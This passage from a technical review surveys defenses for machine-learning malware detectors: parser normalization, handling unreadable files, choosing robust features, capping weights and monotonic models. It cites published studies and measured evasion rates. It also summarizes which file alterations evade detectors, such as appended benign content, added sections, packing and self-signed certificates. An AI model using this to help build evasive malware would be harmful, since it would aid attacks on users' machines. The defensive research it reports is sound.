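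The published tests are weak evidence about false positives. All the benign files that Abusnaina and colleagues used came from default installations of Windows, so their 1% false positive rate may not hold for installers from other companies. PEberus had to stay below 1% on files the contest organizers kept secret, but that is a loose limit for a working product. A more careful parser would leave appended data out of the file's overall statistics, recognize common installer formats, and unpack and score the contents separately. That takes more time and more code, and each unpacker is another parser that an attacker can try to confuse.

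Signed programs need different treatment because Authenticode, Microsoft's system for signing programs, normally stores the signature after the last section too. A parser that removes appended data before checking the signature discards some of the best evidence that a program is legitimate. The signature also helps detect tampering, since changing the signed bytes invalidates it.

A signature check has to confirm that the signature matches the file and leads back to an issuer that Windows trusts. Nisi and colleagues cite 2017 work by Kim and others, who found that some antivirus products failed to analyze malware carrying a signature copied from a benign program. In the Microsoft contest, one entrant signed malware with home-made certificates, and 18% of those files got past PEberus.

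### Content in an ordinary section

An attacker can also put the borrowed content into a new section and list it in the section table. The file is still well-formed, and Windows loads the new section like any other, so even a parser that imitates the loader perfectly will keep it. To find out that the program never uses the content, a detector would have to trace how the code runs and what data it reads. Abusnaina and colleagues consider this too slow for an endpoint.

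In their test, added sections lowered the trees' detection rate from 54.5% to 30.7%, and applying all three clean-ups together lowered it further. One commercial engine's rate fell from 73% to 14%, and was 13.5% when the files were normalized first. A new model worked better. It describes each section separately, so an added section leaves the description of the others intact. It detected 51.3% of the malware with added sections, compared with 51.7% without them.

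The contest results are more favorable to PEberus. Five attackers tried to disguise 50 malicious programs, and 23% of the altered files that still worked evaded PEberus, compared with 58% and 94% for the two rival defenses. No file with benign content appended or placed in a new section evaded it. But PEberus flags a file if any of its checks or models does, and the results don't show how much the parser's checks contributed. The check for repeated sections catches only attackers who add the same content twice.

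One team got all 50 programs past PEberus by encrypting each one inside another program. Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that a detector limited to static analysis can't handle this attack, because the encrypted content sits where programs normally keep data and the outer program uses the code that decrypts it.

### Files that the parser cannot read

Researchers often exclude files they can't parse from their tests. A product can't skip these files, because somebody is waiting to open them. If it labels them malicious, it raises false alarms, and if it labels them benign, attackers have a reason to make malware it can't parse.

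Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024) measured both choices in *SLIFER*. Their detector checks a file against about 2,700 YARA rules, then scores it with MalConv and with decision trees that use EMBER features. If none of these flags the file, an emulator (software that imitates Windows) runs it, and another model scores its behavior. When a step fails, the file moves on to the next step. The tests used one collection of about 5,000 malicious files from before 2018 and 3,446 benign files, and another of 17,500 malicious and 10,000 benign files from 2022. Each pair of figures below gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate.

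| Files and detector | Could not analyze | Failures count as benign | Failures count as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older files, trees only | 5.4% | 91%, 0.41% | 92%, 12% |
| Older files, whole pipeline | 19% | 94%, 4.1% | 97%, 38% |
| 2022 files, trees only | 0.036% | 75%, 0.28% | 75%, 0.36% |
| 2022 files, whole pipeline | 20% | 89%, 6.4% | 96%, 26% |

The researchers recommend counting a file as benign when processing fails. The older files support this, since the table implies that about 400 of the roughly 450 that the trees could not process were benign. At a false positive rate of 12%, a million benign files would cause 120,000 false alarms.

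The recommendation fits the emulator better than the parser. The emulator caused most of the pipeline's failures, and when run alone it failed on 39% of the older files and 45% of the newer ones. Feature extraction for the trees failed on almost none of the 2022 files, and counting those failures as malicious added only 0.08 points to the false positive rate. A vendor could reasonably be strict about parser failures and lenient about emulator failures, but only after measuring them on its own customers' files, because strictness worked very badly on the older collection.

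Treating files as benign when analysis fails also lets malware through. Ponte and colleagues took 1,000 malicious files that the trees detected and added sections from benign programs, which produced 388 altered files that evaded the trees. The whole pipeline had caught all of the originals. It caught 86% of the altered versions, or 93% if failures counted as malicious, so the benign default accounted for about half of the malware that got through. With appended data instead of new sections, the rates were 87% and 95%.

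The emulator failed on about a third of the original files and about as many of the altered ones, and the attacks were not designed to make anything crash. The added content only helped the malware pass the earlier steps and reach the emulator, which couldn't run it. An attacker who deliberately made files unreadable might do better, but the study did not test that.

Signatures made up for some of this. Removing the YARA rules cut the pipeline's detection of malware with added sections from 86% to 71%, while removing the emulator instead cut it to 76%. The borrowed sections sometimes contained patterns that the rules recognized. Other rules apply only to files below a certain size, and added content pushed some malware over the limit. If the extra size comes from appended data, running those rules on a normalized copy should restore the match, but SLIFER did not include normalization.

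A detector can give different verdicts to different unreadable files. MalConv, for instance, processed every file in both collections. Joyce and colleagues designed the EMBER2024 software to extract a limited set of features from files it can't parse properly, so the trees can still score them. The loader constraints that Nisi and colleagues wrote can help determine whether Windows would load such a file. If Windows would refuse it, the file can't run as a program on that machine, and the product can safely hold off on an alarm. If Windows would load it, the mismatch with the parser is suspicious, and there is little sign that ordinary software produces it. The constraints need upkeep because the researchers extracted them by hand and the newest loader they covered was from Windows 10 version 1909.

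## Dropping fragile features and capping their weight

Text copied from a benign program into an ordinary, well-formed section gets past even a careful parser and reaches the model. Its effect on the score depends on which features the model uses and how much weight each one has. A vendor can drop the features that attackers change most easily, as BlackBerry Cylance did in 2019, or keep them and limit their influence.

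### What a feature costs to change

To drop the right features, a vendor needs some estimate of what each one costs an attacker to change. Incer and colleagues made such estimates for about 200,000 features that Miller and others had extracted from VirusTotal reports. They counted a change as easy only if it costs the attacker little and does not risk breaking the malware. Since each feature is either on or off, there are four cases:

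- **Hard to change.** The attacker cannot cheaply switch the feature on or off.
- **Easy to switch on only.** An example is the import of a Windows function.
- **Easy to switch off only.** An example is a trusted company's digital signature.
- **Easy both ways.** The attacker can move to a new server and so change the network address that the malware contacts.

The researchers dropped the features that are easy to both raise and lower. Features that are easy to change in only one direction stay useful in a monotonic model, whose score never falls when a feature value rises. To fit this model, they inverted the signature feature so that it is 1 when the trusted signature is missing, which means stripping the signature can only raise the value.

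Miller's features came in 13 categories, and Incer and colleagues kept eight of them, one only in part.

| Category | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Static imports; dynamic imports | Kept both | Removing a function that the malware uses takes work |
| File operations; process operations; registry operations | Kept all three | Removing one may break the malware |
| Digital signatures | Kept | Malware authors rarely get a trusted signature |
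| Packer detection | Kept | Attackers who pack their malware have a reason to do so |
| Results of heuristic tools | Kept in part | Only some fit a monotonic model |
| Header metadata | Dropped | Easy to edit |
| Entropy, section hashes and resource lists | Dropped | Easy to change |
| Network addresses | Dropped | Attackers can use a proxy or another server |
| Names of mutexes, the locks that stop malware from infecting a machine twice | Dropped | Easy to rename |
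| Sequences of Windows calls | Dropped | Extra calls that do nothing probably break up the sequence |

Incer and colleagues rewrote several of the feature categories they kept. An attacker can easily replace a static import, which the file lists, with a dynamic one, which the program requests while it runs, so they merged the two. Miller had used a separate feature for each packer, and changing packers would have switched one of those features off, so Incer and colleagues used a single feature that is on if any packer is present. They trusted only signers who had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data, and then checked the list by hand. They replaced counts with thresholds at powers of two, such as whether a program opened at least 32 files. Malware can open more files to cross a threshold, but to get back below it, the malware would have to give up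 operations it may need.

About 100,000 features remained. The trained trees most often used a reputation flag from the security company Symantec, which appeared 415 times. The flag reflects how often other people's computers had run the program. The packer feature came next with 213 uses, and the most-used import had 103. An attacker can't earn a good reputation by editing a file, which makes the flag a robust feature. But new benign programs also lack a reputation, so a model that relies on the flag may treat them unfairly.

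These choices suit a vendor's servers better than a static model on a laptop. The dynamic imports and the file, process and registry operations came from running each program in a sandbox. A model that only reads the file still has the static imports, but packing hides most of them. Removing an import from an unpacked program is harder because, as Gimenez and colleagues point out, it takes the source code, which criminals who rent malware may not have.

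Incer and colleagues used their own judgement to decide which features are easy to manipulate. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, looked up prices for a related problem, spam accounts on Twitter. In the 6,125 advertisements they collected from an underground forum, accounts with names of at most four characters cost $1,598 on average, against $298 for those with longer names. The researchers therefore treated short names as expensive to acquire and the length of longer names as a "low-cost" feature, one that an attacker can set to any value without much time, effort or money. For Windows malware, the price of a stolen signing certificate might be a similar guide.

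### Why proportions are fragile

A feature can be fragile even when the attacker can't remove the thing it measures. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of readable text. EMBER includes a histogram of the characters in a file's text strings. Deleting strings that the malware needs may be difficult, but adding strings made of other characters lowers the share of any given one. If k of a file's n characters have a certain value and the attacker adds m different ones, the share falls from

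k / n to k / (n + m)

and gets as close to zero as the attacker likes. The count k does not fall at all.

Averages have the same weakness. Suppose a section holds 10,000 random bytes, as encrypted content would. Its entropy is close to 8 bits per byte, or 80,000 bits in total. Padding it with 30,000 zeros lowers the entropy per byte to 2.8, which no longer looks like encryption, but raises the total to about 112,000 bits. Adding bytes never lowers the total. That may be why Incer and colleagues dropped entropy as too easy to change, while Gimenez and colleagues kept the total entropy of a section.

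Proportions are useful, though, because they let a model compare small programs with large ones. With raw counts, a large benign program has a lot of everything, including things that would be suspicious in a small program.

### Forty features against thousands

Gimenez and colleagues tested how much the choice of features matters. They picked 40 features that are hard to reduce automatically without the source code. Some were quantities, such as the numbers of sections, statically imported functions, and certain keywords in those functions' names. Others were signs of tampering, such as a missing signature.

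They needed complete programs to extract both their own features and EMBER's from the same files. Their collection held 67,000 malicious files, 100 from each of 670 families, and 16,611 benign files from Windows installations and online software repositories. They trained the models on 12,000 files of each kind, with the malicious ones drawn from 120 families. They tested the models on the 550 families not used in training and the remaining 4,611 benign files.

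To measure robustness, the researchers ran eight automated attacks on each of 200 correctly detected malicious files, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The attacks preserve the program's behavior and use only the model's output. The robustness figures below give the share of files that no attack got past the model. The paper defines robustness as the share that at least one attack got past the model, but its results fit only the reverse, since a model that every file evaded has a robustness of 0%. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a model scores a random malicious file above a random benign one, and 50% is no better than guessing.

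| Model | 40 features: AUC | 40 features: robustness | EMBER: AUC | EMBER: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Nearest neighbors | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |

A random forest is a set of decision trees that are trained separately and then vote. With EMBER's features, 38 of the 200 malicious files evaded the forest. With the 40 hand-picked features, only three did, but AUC fell by 1.6 points. Gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model Anderson and Roth used, lost more than five points of AUC. The same change of features raised the robustness of the nearest-neighbors model, which gives a file the label of the most similar training files, from zero to 93.5%.

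A model with a monotonic constraint is still vulnerable if its features are fragile. When the researchers applied the constraint to gradient-boosted trees with EMBER's features, the attacks still succeeded on 26.5% of the files, because added material can lower the values of many of those features. The same constraint with the 40 features stopped every attack, but the AUC fell to 76.2%.

AUC averages over all thresholds, so it is a poor measure of how much malware a model detects at the very low false positive rates that products need. The test also had only 4,611 benign files, too few to measure this well, since a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean fewer than five false positives.

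Choosing features by hand takes someone who knows both the file format and the attacks. Gimenez and colleagues also tried an automatic method, which compared the features of 1,033 altered programs with those of the originals and kept only the features that no attack had lowered. It rejected the byte and string features. On the remaining features, the random forest reached an AUC of 95.2% and gradient-boosted trees 93.8%, and no attack succeeded against either. The automatic selection did slightly better than the experts' 40 features in both AUC and resistance to attack.

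They compared this with adversarial training, which keeps all the features and adds altered malware to the training data. This gave a higher AUC, 97.6% for both kinds of trees, but about 5% of attacks succeeded. Their own neural network, ERDALT, which learns to combine fragile features into more robust ones, had an AUC of 93.0% and a robustness of 96.0%.

The perfect scores need some caution, because even if none of 200 files evades a model, the true evasion rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The altered programs used to select features also seem to have come from the same software package as the test attacks, so the result mainly shows that the method works against attacks the defender already knows. A new attack could lower the value of a feature that none of the old ones affected. Someone with the malware's source code could also change many of the 40 hand-picked features.

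In the 2024 edition of EMBER's features, Joyce and colleagues used fewer inputs for section names, which a malware author can choose freely. But they added the Rich header, an undocumented record that Microsoft's build tools leave in a program and that the program does not need in order to run.

### A cap on every weight

Some fragile features are too informative to drop. Attackers can easily add text strings to a file, but strings also reveal a lot about malware whose author has not tried to hide them. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) kept such features and capped their weights in DREBIN, the Android detector that Pierazzi and colleagues later attacked.

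DREBIN describes an app by a long list of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests, the system functions its code calls, and the web addresses it contains. It is a linear model, which means that it adds up one weight for every feature that is present:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here xₖ is 1 if the app has feature k and 0 if not, wₖ is the weight of that feature, and b is a constant. The app counts as malicious if f(x) is 0 or more. Training looks for the weights that minimize

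½ Σ wₖ² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

where yᵢ is +1 if training app i is malicious and −1 if it is benign. The second sum penalizes every training app whose score is on the wrong side of zero or too close to it. The first sum discourages large weights, and C sets the balance between the two. Demontis and colleagues added one condition, a lower and an upper limit for every weight:

lₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ uₖ

*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) explains that the aim of capping weights is to spread them more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. If every weight is between −c and c, changing K features lowers the score by at most K × c. An app with a score of s therefore stays flagged until the attacker has changed more than s / c features.

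Suppose a malicious program's features add up to a score of +6, and the detector labels a program benign only if its score is below 0. If the model has learned benign features worth −4 each, an attacker can evade detection by adding two of them, which lowers the score to −2. If those features are capped at −0.5 each, the attacker needs to add thirteen, because twelve only lower the score to 0.

Caps can also cause false alarms on benign software. A legitimate remote-administration tool might score +6 on suspicious features but avoid a false alarm because it has two benign features worth −4 each. Under the cap, it too would need thirteen benign features to pass. A capped model has to draw on many features, some of them redundant, instead of relying on a few.

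Demontis and colleagues tested the method on 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, using the 10,000 most informative features. They simulated an attacker who knew the whole model and changed the features with the largest weights first. At a 1% false positive rate, two changes lowered the ordinary model's detection rate to 60%, while it took fifteen to lower the capped model's that far. The largest weight was 2.5 in the ordinary model and 0.5 in the capped one. The cap only slightly lowered the detection rate on unaltered malware.

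The capped model also gave benign features smaller weights than malicious ones, so the best attack on it was to remove features, which is harder than adding them. The researchers also tried dropping every feature except those from the app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, because an attacker can't easily remove anything from that file. A capped model trained on the manifest alone detected much less unaltered malware.

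The formula allows a different cap for each feature, and SecML, a software library that includes this classifier, lets the user cap only chosen features. A detector could cap text strings tightly and leave the weight of a trusted signature uncapped. Demontis and colleagues saw the appeal of this but thought that treating all features alike might work better in practice, since it can be hard to tell which ones are difficult to manipulate.

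### When additions cost nothing

Thirteen additions are more work than two only if each one takes some effort. In the example, a thousand additions at −0.5 each would lower the score by 500. Tightening the cap to −0.01 raises the number needed to 601, but if the features are ten-character text strings, they add up to about six kilobytes.

For a program with a score of +6 to stay flagged after an attacker freely adds N features, the cap can be no larger than 6 / N, or 0.0006 for 10,000 additions. With that cap, 200 such features would lower a benign program's score by at most 0.12, so the vendor might as well drop them.

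Demontis and colleagues acknowledged that, after enough changes, the features of altered malware become so similar to those of benign apps that no learning method can separate the two well. They attributed this weakness to the choice of features and expected it to matter less in practice, because changing many features without breaking an app or leaving obvious traces should be difficult.

Pierazzi and colleagues showed that evading this capped model, with a maximum weight of 0.25, was not so difficult. They altered real apps by adding working code from benign ones, and each piece of code brought many features with it. Some attempts failed because of errors in the program-analysis software, but every altered app they managed to build evaded both the capped model and the ordinary one. The cap forced them to change more features, but the size and structure of the apps mostly stayed within the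 normal range for benign apps. They concluded that counting changed features, as Demontis and colleagues had done, overestimates the strength of the defense.

The cap also reduced performance more than in the original test. Of 5,952 unaltered malicious apps, the ordinary model caught 5,330 (90%) and the capped one 4,108 (69%). Some of this gap may come from where the threshold fell, because Pierazzi and colleagues had chosen the cap to lower the AUC by no more than 2%.

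Other defenses can appear strong against small changes and fail against large ones. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested PAD-SMA, an Android defense that does not cap feature weights. Their attack succeeded 36.34% of the time with fewer than ten changed features and 94.56% with no limit. PAD-SMA had kept its accuracy above 83.45% against 15 earlier attacks that also had no limit, so its apparent strength depended heavily on the choice of attacks.

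### Caps in tree models

Many detectors for Windows programs use decision trees, which have no single weight per feature to cap. A question about file size may appear in dozens of trees, and its effect on the score depends on the answers to other questions. Chen and colleagues therefore limited the effect itself. Their "stability" property requires that

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c

for any two inputs x and x′ that differ only in one chosen feature, where F is the score.

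Their training method adds one tree at a time. After each addition, a solver searches all possible inputs for a pair that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the method retrains the model with that pair as a constraint and searches again, until no such pair exists. The guarantee therefore covers every possible input, so it still holds under drift, while a result that holds only for test files may not.

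Chen and colleagues applied the limit to eight low-cost features out of 15 on the Twitter spam accounts. The model detected 86.0% of spam accounts at a 2.1% false positive rate, compared with 87.0% at 2.3% for ordinary trees. The limit reduced detection only slightly, partly because it was loose. They set c at 8, while a score of about 3.9 corresponds to 98% confidence under the usual conversion, so one feature could still reverse a confident verdict.

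A stricter property, "high confidence", rules that out. If the model gives an account at least a 98% probability of being spam, no change to any one low-cost feature can make the model classify it as legitimate. A model with this property detected 86.1% of the spam at a 2.6% false positive rate. The guarantee does not cover changes to several low-cost features at once, which adding text or code to a program usually causes. The researchers partly closed this gap by sorting the eight features into four pairs and requiring that an attacker change features from at least two pairs. Detection fell to 85.5%, and the false positive rate rose to 3.2%.

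The study did not test the method on malware files, and it may be hard to apply to them. Training on 36,000 Twitter accounts took a median of 29 hours, compared with about a minute for ordinary trees. The EMBER malware dataset has far more files and features than the Twitter dataset.

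## Models in which additions can only raise the score

Capping each weight forces an attacker to add more benign material, but this helps little when adding material is easy. In a monotonic model, raising a feature value can never lower the score, so adding benign material doesn't help the attacker. Microsoft has used such models in its antivirus service since 2018. They resist content injection, but they catch less malware than ordinary models on files that haven't been manipulated to evade detection.

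### The argument, premise by premise

For two lists of feature values, write x ≤ x′ if every value in x′ is at least as high as the matching value in x. A model f is monotonic if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

for every possible pair of lists. Let P be a malicious file, P′ the attacker's altered version, φ the step that extracts features, and τ the score at which the detector calls a file malicious. The security argument has three premises:

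1. The attacker's changes never lower a feature value, so φ(P) ≤ φ(P′).
2. The model is monotonic, so f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)).
3. The detector flags the original file, so f(φ(P)) ≥ τ.

Together they give f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ, which means that the detector also flags the altered file.

This argument holds however much the attacker adds to the file, even if they have a full copy of the model. It also holds for files that don't resemble the training data, so drift doesn't invalidate it. But it covers only malware that the model already detects. A malicious file that scores below the threshold gets through without any changes.

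A vendor can check the second premise by inspecting the model and can measure how often the third holds. The first premise, about what attackers can do to files, is the weakest of the three.

Some features should only be able to lower the score, which is safe if attackers can't easily produce them. In their study of Twitter spam, Chen and colleagues suggest a model whose score can only fall as an account gains followers, because fake accounts with many followers are expensive.

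### Building the constraint into a model

Logistic regression, like the linear model in DREBIN, adds up one weight for every feature that is present, plus a constant. It is monotonic if none of the weights is negative. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, achieved this by resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step. Only the constant b can then pull the score down, and the model calls a file malicious if

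w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≥ |b|

Features typical of benign software end up with a weight of zero. They influence training by helping to determine how large |b| should be, but they don't affect the verdict on a new file.

Suppose a small model has three features: the file can write into another program's memory, it starts itself when the user logs in, and it contains text from a popular game. A score of 0 or more means malicious. The ordinary version has weights of 3, 2 and −5 and a constant of −1. The monotonic version has weights of 3, 2 and 0. Because it can't use the game's text to clear games, training has lowered its constant to −4, so it needs more evidence to flag a file.

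| Program | Ordinary model | Monotonic model |
|---|---|---|
| Malware with the first two features | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 |
| The same malware with the game's text added | 4 − 5 = −1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Simpler malware that only writes into memory | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| The real game, with all three features | 4 − 5 = −1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The added text gets the malware past the ordinary model but has no effect on the monotonic one. However, the monotonic model misses the simpler malware and raises a false alarm on the game. The game and the altered malware have the same features here, so any model must give them the same score. The ordinary model classifies both as harmless, while the monotonic model flags both.

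Decision trees have no weights on features, so they need a different constraint. XGBoost, which Incer and colleagues used to train their trees, has a setting that lists the direction in which each feature may move the score, and it bounds the values in each tree accordingly. Suppose a tree first splits on whether a file can write into another program's memory, and gives −1 for no and +1 for yes. The software picks a dividing value between them, say 0. Later splits can refine both values, but every result on the "yes" side must be at least 0 and every result on the "no" side at most 0. Without these bounds, a later split on the "yes" side could lead to −2, and some files could then lower their score by gaining the feature. A sum of monotonic trees is also monotonic.

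Chen and colleagues' method of searching for violations and retraining can also enforce monotonicity. In their example, a model for detecting web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency scored a page with three background processes below an otherwise identical page with one. The solver found this violation, and retraining corrected it. In their tests, the resulting models performed as well as or better than those from methods designed only for monotonicity.

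Neural networks need the constraint in more places. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, compares an ordinary network to a hand-written rule of the form "A and B and not C means malware", which an attacker defeats by adding C. A network with no negative weights can't learn such a rule. On DREBIN's Android data, an attack that only added features succeeded for 96.7% of the malware against an ordinary network and for none of it against the constrained one. Both networks missed 6.29% of unaltered malware, but the constraint raised the false positive rate from 0.21% to 0.75%. Penalizing negative weights did worse on every measure than forbidding them.

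Constraining only the last layer does not work, because the earlier layers can still turn an added feature into a lower intermediate value. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested such a network in *More Is Never Less*, and an attacker with full knowledge of it still evaded it every time.

### Detection of later malware

Incer and colleagues used 1.1 million Windows programs and 5.7 million VirusTotal scans from 2011 to 2014. They counted a program as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it. To imitate real use, they chose five dates, trained on 500,000 scans from before each date, and tested on the 40,000 scans immediately after it.

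On average, the monotonic trees detected 61.9% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while ordinary trees detected 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call this difference of about 13 points the cost of security. It ranged from 8 points in July 2013 to 20 in June 2014.

The ordinary model used all 200,000 or so features, while the monotonic one used only the half that the researchers had judged hard to lower. Some of the 13-point loss comes from the dropped features and some from the constraint, and the study does not separate them. It also did not test the monotonic model on altered malware, so the claim that it is robust rests on the argument above and on the researchers' judgement of the features.

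Drift hurt both models. The monotonic model from March 2013 detected 57% of malware at first and 44% in June 2014, while its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. The ordinary model's detection rate fell from 68% to 47%, and its false positive rate rose from 0.9% to 3.8%. The guarantee still held for any file that the monotonic model flagged, but that model flagged a smaller share of malicious files than it had at first.

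Retraining may also strengthen the first premise. Malware can contain suspicious features that it doesn't need, such as an unused import, and its author can remove them without breaking it. Incer and colleagues expect attackers to remove such features over time, so that a retrained model relies more on the features that malware needs.

They also tried flagging a file if either model flagged it. To keep false alarms near 1%, each model had to use a stricter threshold than it would alone. In one test, a monotonic model that detected 56% of malware and an ordinary model that detected 69% together detected 73%, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. This was nearly as good as using the ordinary model alone, which detected 74% at 0.9% on the same files. If attackers add benign features to every malicious file, the pair still catches the 56% that the monotonic model detects. For a vendor that can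 run two models, this is a much better trade-off than replacing the ordinary model, and it is close to what Microsoft did.

### Microsoft's monotonic models

Inspired by this research, Microsoft added its first monotonic models, which were logistic regressions, to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus product in late 2018. By July 2019 it had three, each meant for a different kind of attack. One of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model blocked.

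The monotonic models run beside the ordinary ones, and another model combines the results. Microsoft acknowledged that the monotonic models detect less malware overall, but said they catch attacks that the ordinary models would miss because of clean features. The count of 200,000 devices supports this, although Microsoft did not publish the monotonic models' false positive rate or say how much of that malware attackers had deliberately altered.

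Microsoft's main example was LockerGoga, ransomware that appeared in early 2019 and that attackers used against industrial companies. They signed a version of it with a certificate from a trusted issuer. According to Microsoft, criminals often obtain such certificates by impersonating a legitimate registered business. An ordinary model that has learned to associate valid signatures with benign software will lower the file's score. Microsoft's monotonic models ignore the signature and score the file on its suspicious features.

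Incer and colleagues trusted only a checked list of well-known signers, so a signature in the name of a little-known business would not count in a file's favor. A certificate stolen from a company on the list would still help an attacker. Microsoft's approach is safer against theft because it ignores signatures, but it gives up evidence that clears a great deal of legitimate software.

Microsoft also said its monotonic models would stop the attack on Cylance's product. That follows from the argument if the text used in the attack adds features and removes none, but the company did not report a test.

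A July 2025 copy of Microsoft's Defender documentation still lists "adversary-hardened monotonic models" among those that analyze descriptions of suspicious files in the cloud. The sentence is identical to one in *Inside out*, a Microsoft overview from June 2019, so it is good evidence that Microsoft had not announced the models' removal, but weak evidence of how much Microsoft still relied on them.

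### When an alteration lowers a feature

Fleshman and colleagues trained MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, on two million files, with and without a constraint that rules out negative weights. They then attacked each version on 1,000 malicious files by adding a section of bytes chosen to lower the score. The attack succeeded on 95.4% of the files with the ordinary network and on 0.6% with the constrained one. A model with no negative weights can still fail if its features are badly chosen.

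By the argument above, the second figure should have been zero. MalConv fills the unused space after a short file with a special padding value. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network learned to treat padding as a slight sign of malware. Adding a section replaced some of the padding, removing that evidence. The attack worked only on small files where the new section made up half of the final size, and random bytes had the same effect. Fleshman and colleagues proposed fixing the learned numbers that represent padding at zero during training, so that padding could not count as evidence.

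Other attacks have had more success against the constrained network. *Mal2GCN*, a 2021 paper on a different detector with non-negative weights, cites three studies in which appended material still fooled non-negative MalConv. The same kind of network was one of the three models in the 2019 contest that Elastic described. A team that included Ceschin passed all 150 of the contest's tests by altering files in ways that went beyond adding content.

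Features that are proportions cause a larger failure. In the tests by Gimenez and colleagues, adding the monotonic constraint lowered the robustness of an ordinary neural network on EMBER's features from 82.0% to 71.5%. A likely reason is that a monotonic model can treat only high values as suspicious, and many of EMBER's features are proportions that shrink when bytes are added to the file.

No attack succeeded against the monotonic network that used the 40 hand-picked features, but its AUC was only 69.0%, compared with 89.9% for an ordinary network on the same features. A detector with so low an AUC is of little use as the main model in a product.

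Packing breaks the first premise more thoroughly, since it hides the original code, text and most imports at once. In the small model above, packing the malware would remove both suspicious features and leave a score of −4. A vendor could add a feature for packing, but that feature would need a weight of at least 4 to keep every packed version of the malware above the threshold. The model would then flag every packed program, causing many false alarms on legitimate software. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) notes that training sets contain a much higher share of packed malware than of packed benign software, which leads models to associate packing with malice.

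Incer and colleagues counted packing itself against a file, but this doesn't recover the features that packing hides. VirusTotal's sandbox reports, from which they took many of their features, can reveal some of the hidden imports. Fleshman and colleagues left packing out of their threat model and pointed to dynamic analysis as the usual answer. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) describes a large study in which models that only read files could tell packed malware from packed benign software, provided that the training data represented the packers properly and the packers weren't too new. This result is empirical, and the monotonic guarantee doesn't cover it.

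The first premise is easier to defend for a program that is already running. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies monotonic neural networks to the log of a program's actions. The log only gets longer, and no new entry can lower the estimated probability that the program is malicious. Once the model flags a program, harmless-looking actions therefore can't reverse the verdict. Malware can still keep suspicious actions out of the log by waiting or by detecting the sandbox.

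### What benign software loses

If a monotonic model flags a piece of malware, it must also flag any benign program that has all the same features. If x is the malware's feature list, y is the benign program's, and f is the model's score, then x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). Suppose a backup program reads, compresses and rewrites thousands of files, as ransomware does, but also has a settings window, a help file and an uninstaller. Those extra features mark it as a backup program, but the model can't lower its score because of them. The vendor has to accept a false alarm, let the ransomware through, or put the program on an allowlist.

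A monotonic model cannot flag malware without also flagging any benign program that has all of the malware's features. Herzog and colleagues measured how much Android malware this affects. The share was 32% when the model used a fixed list of 10,000 features, 14% with a list of 100,000, and 3% with every feature. Using more features makes it less likely that a benign program has everything the malware has.

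They then compared detectors on 224,965 apps from Google Play. The detectors trained on apps from 2021 and were retrained each month with 400 newly labelled apps added. The tests ran from July 2022 to December 2024. In one series of tests, a well-informed attacker added up to 100 pieces of benign code to every malicious app, and the altered apps also entered the retraining. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a detector both catches most malware and raises few false alarms.

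| Detector | F1 without attack | F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 38.1 | 9.1 |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| Ordinary neural network | 37.5 | 17.4 |
| Network with no negative weights | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| MalSets without its constraint | 48.1 | 36.7 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 |

No attack evaded any of the monotonic models. Under attack, the monotonic trees did better than ordinary trees, but the network with no negative weights did worse than the ordinary network because it detected so little malware. Even before any attack, its F1 was 64.9% lower than the ordinary network's, and the monotonic trees' F1 was 37.2% lower than the ordinary trees'. Each monotonic model used the same features as its ordinary counterpart, so the constraint caused the loss, whereas dropped features may have caused it in Incer and colleagues' study.

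MalSets, the researchers' own design, loses less. A general-purpose text model converts each feature, such as a permission or a web address, into a list of numbers, and a small network turns each list into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the highest value across all features. An extra feature can raise these maximums but never lower them, so only the final layer needs non-negative weights, and the rest of the network can learn whatever separates malware from benign apps. Because the text model can handle any string, MalSets can also use features that first appeared after training, while detectors with the fixed list of 10,000 could use only about 27% of a typical app's strings in the test period.

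Even so, the constraint lowered MalSets' F1 by 20.2%. Under attack, the constrained version scored only slightly higher than the unconstrained one, 38.4 against 36.7, because the unconstrained version recovered by learning from altered apps every month. When retraining included no altered apps, the best-informed attacker evaded the unconstrained version 96.5% of the time. A vendor that quickly obtains and labels altered malware therefore has less need of the constraint.

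These results may not carry over to Windows. All the Android features tested are strings that are either present or absent, while Windows detectors also use header values and byte statistics. The researchers note that attackers on other platforms pack, rename and delete things as well as adding them, and that removing malicious features without breaking the malware remains an open problem.

### Learning features that only rise

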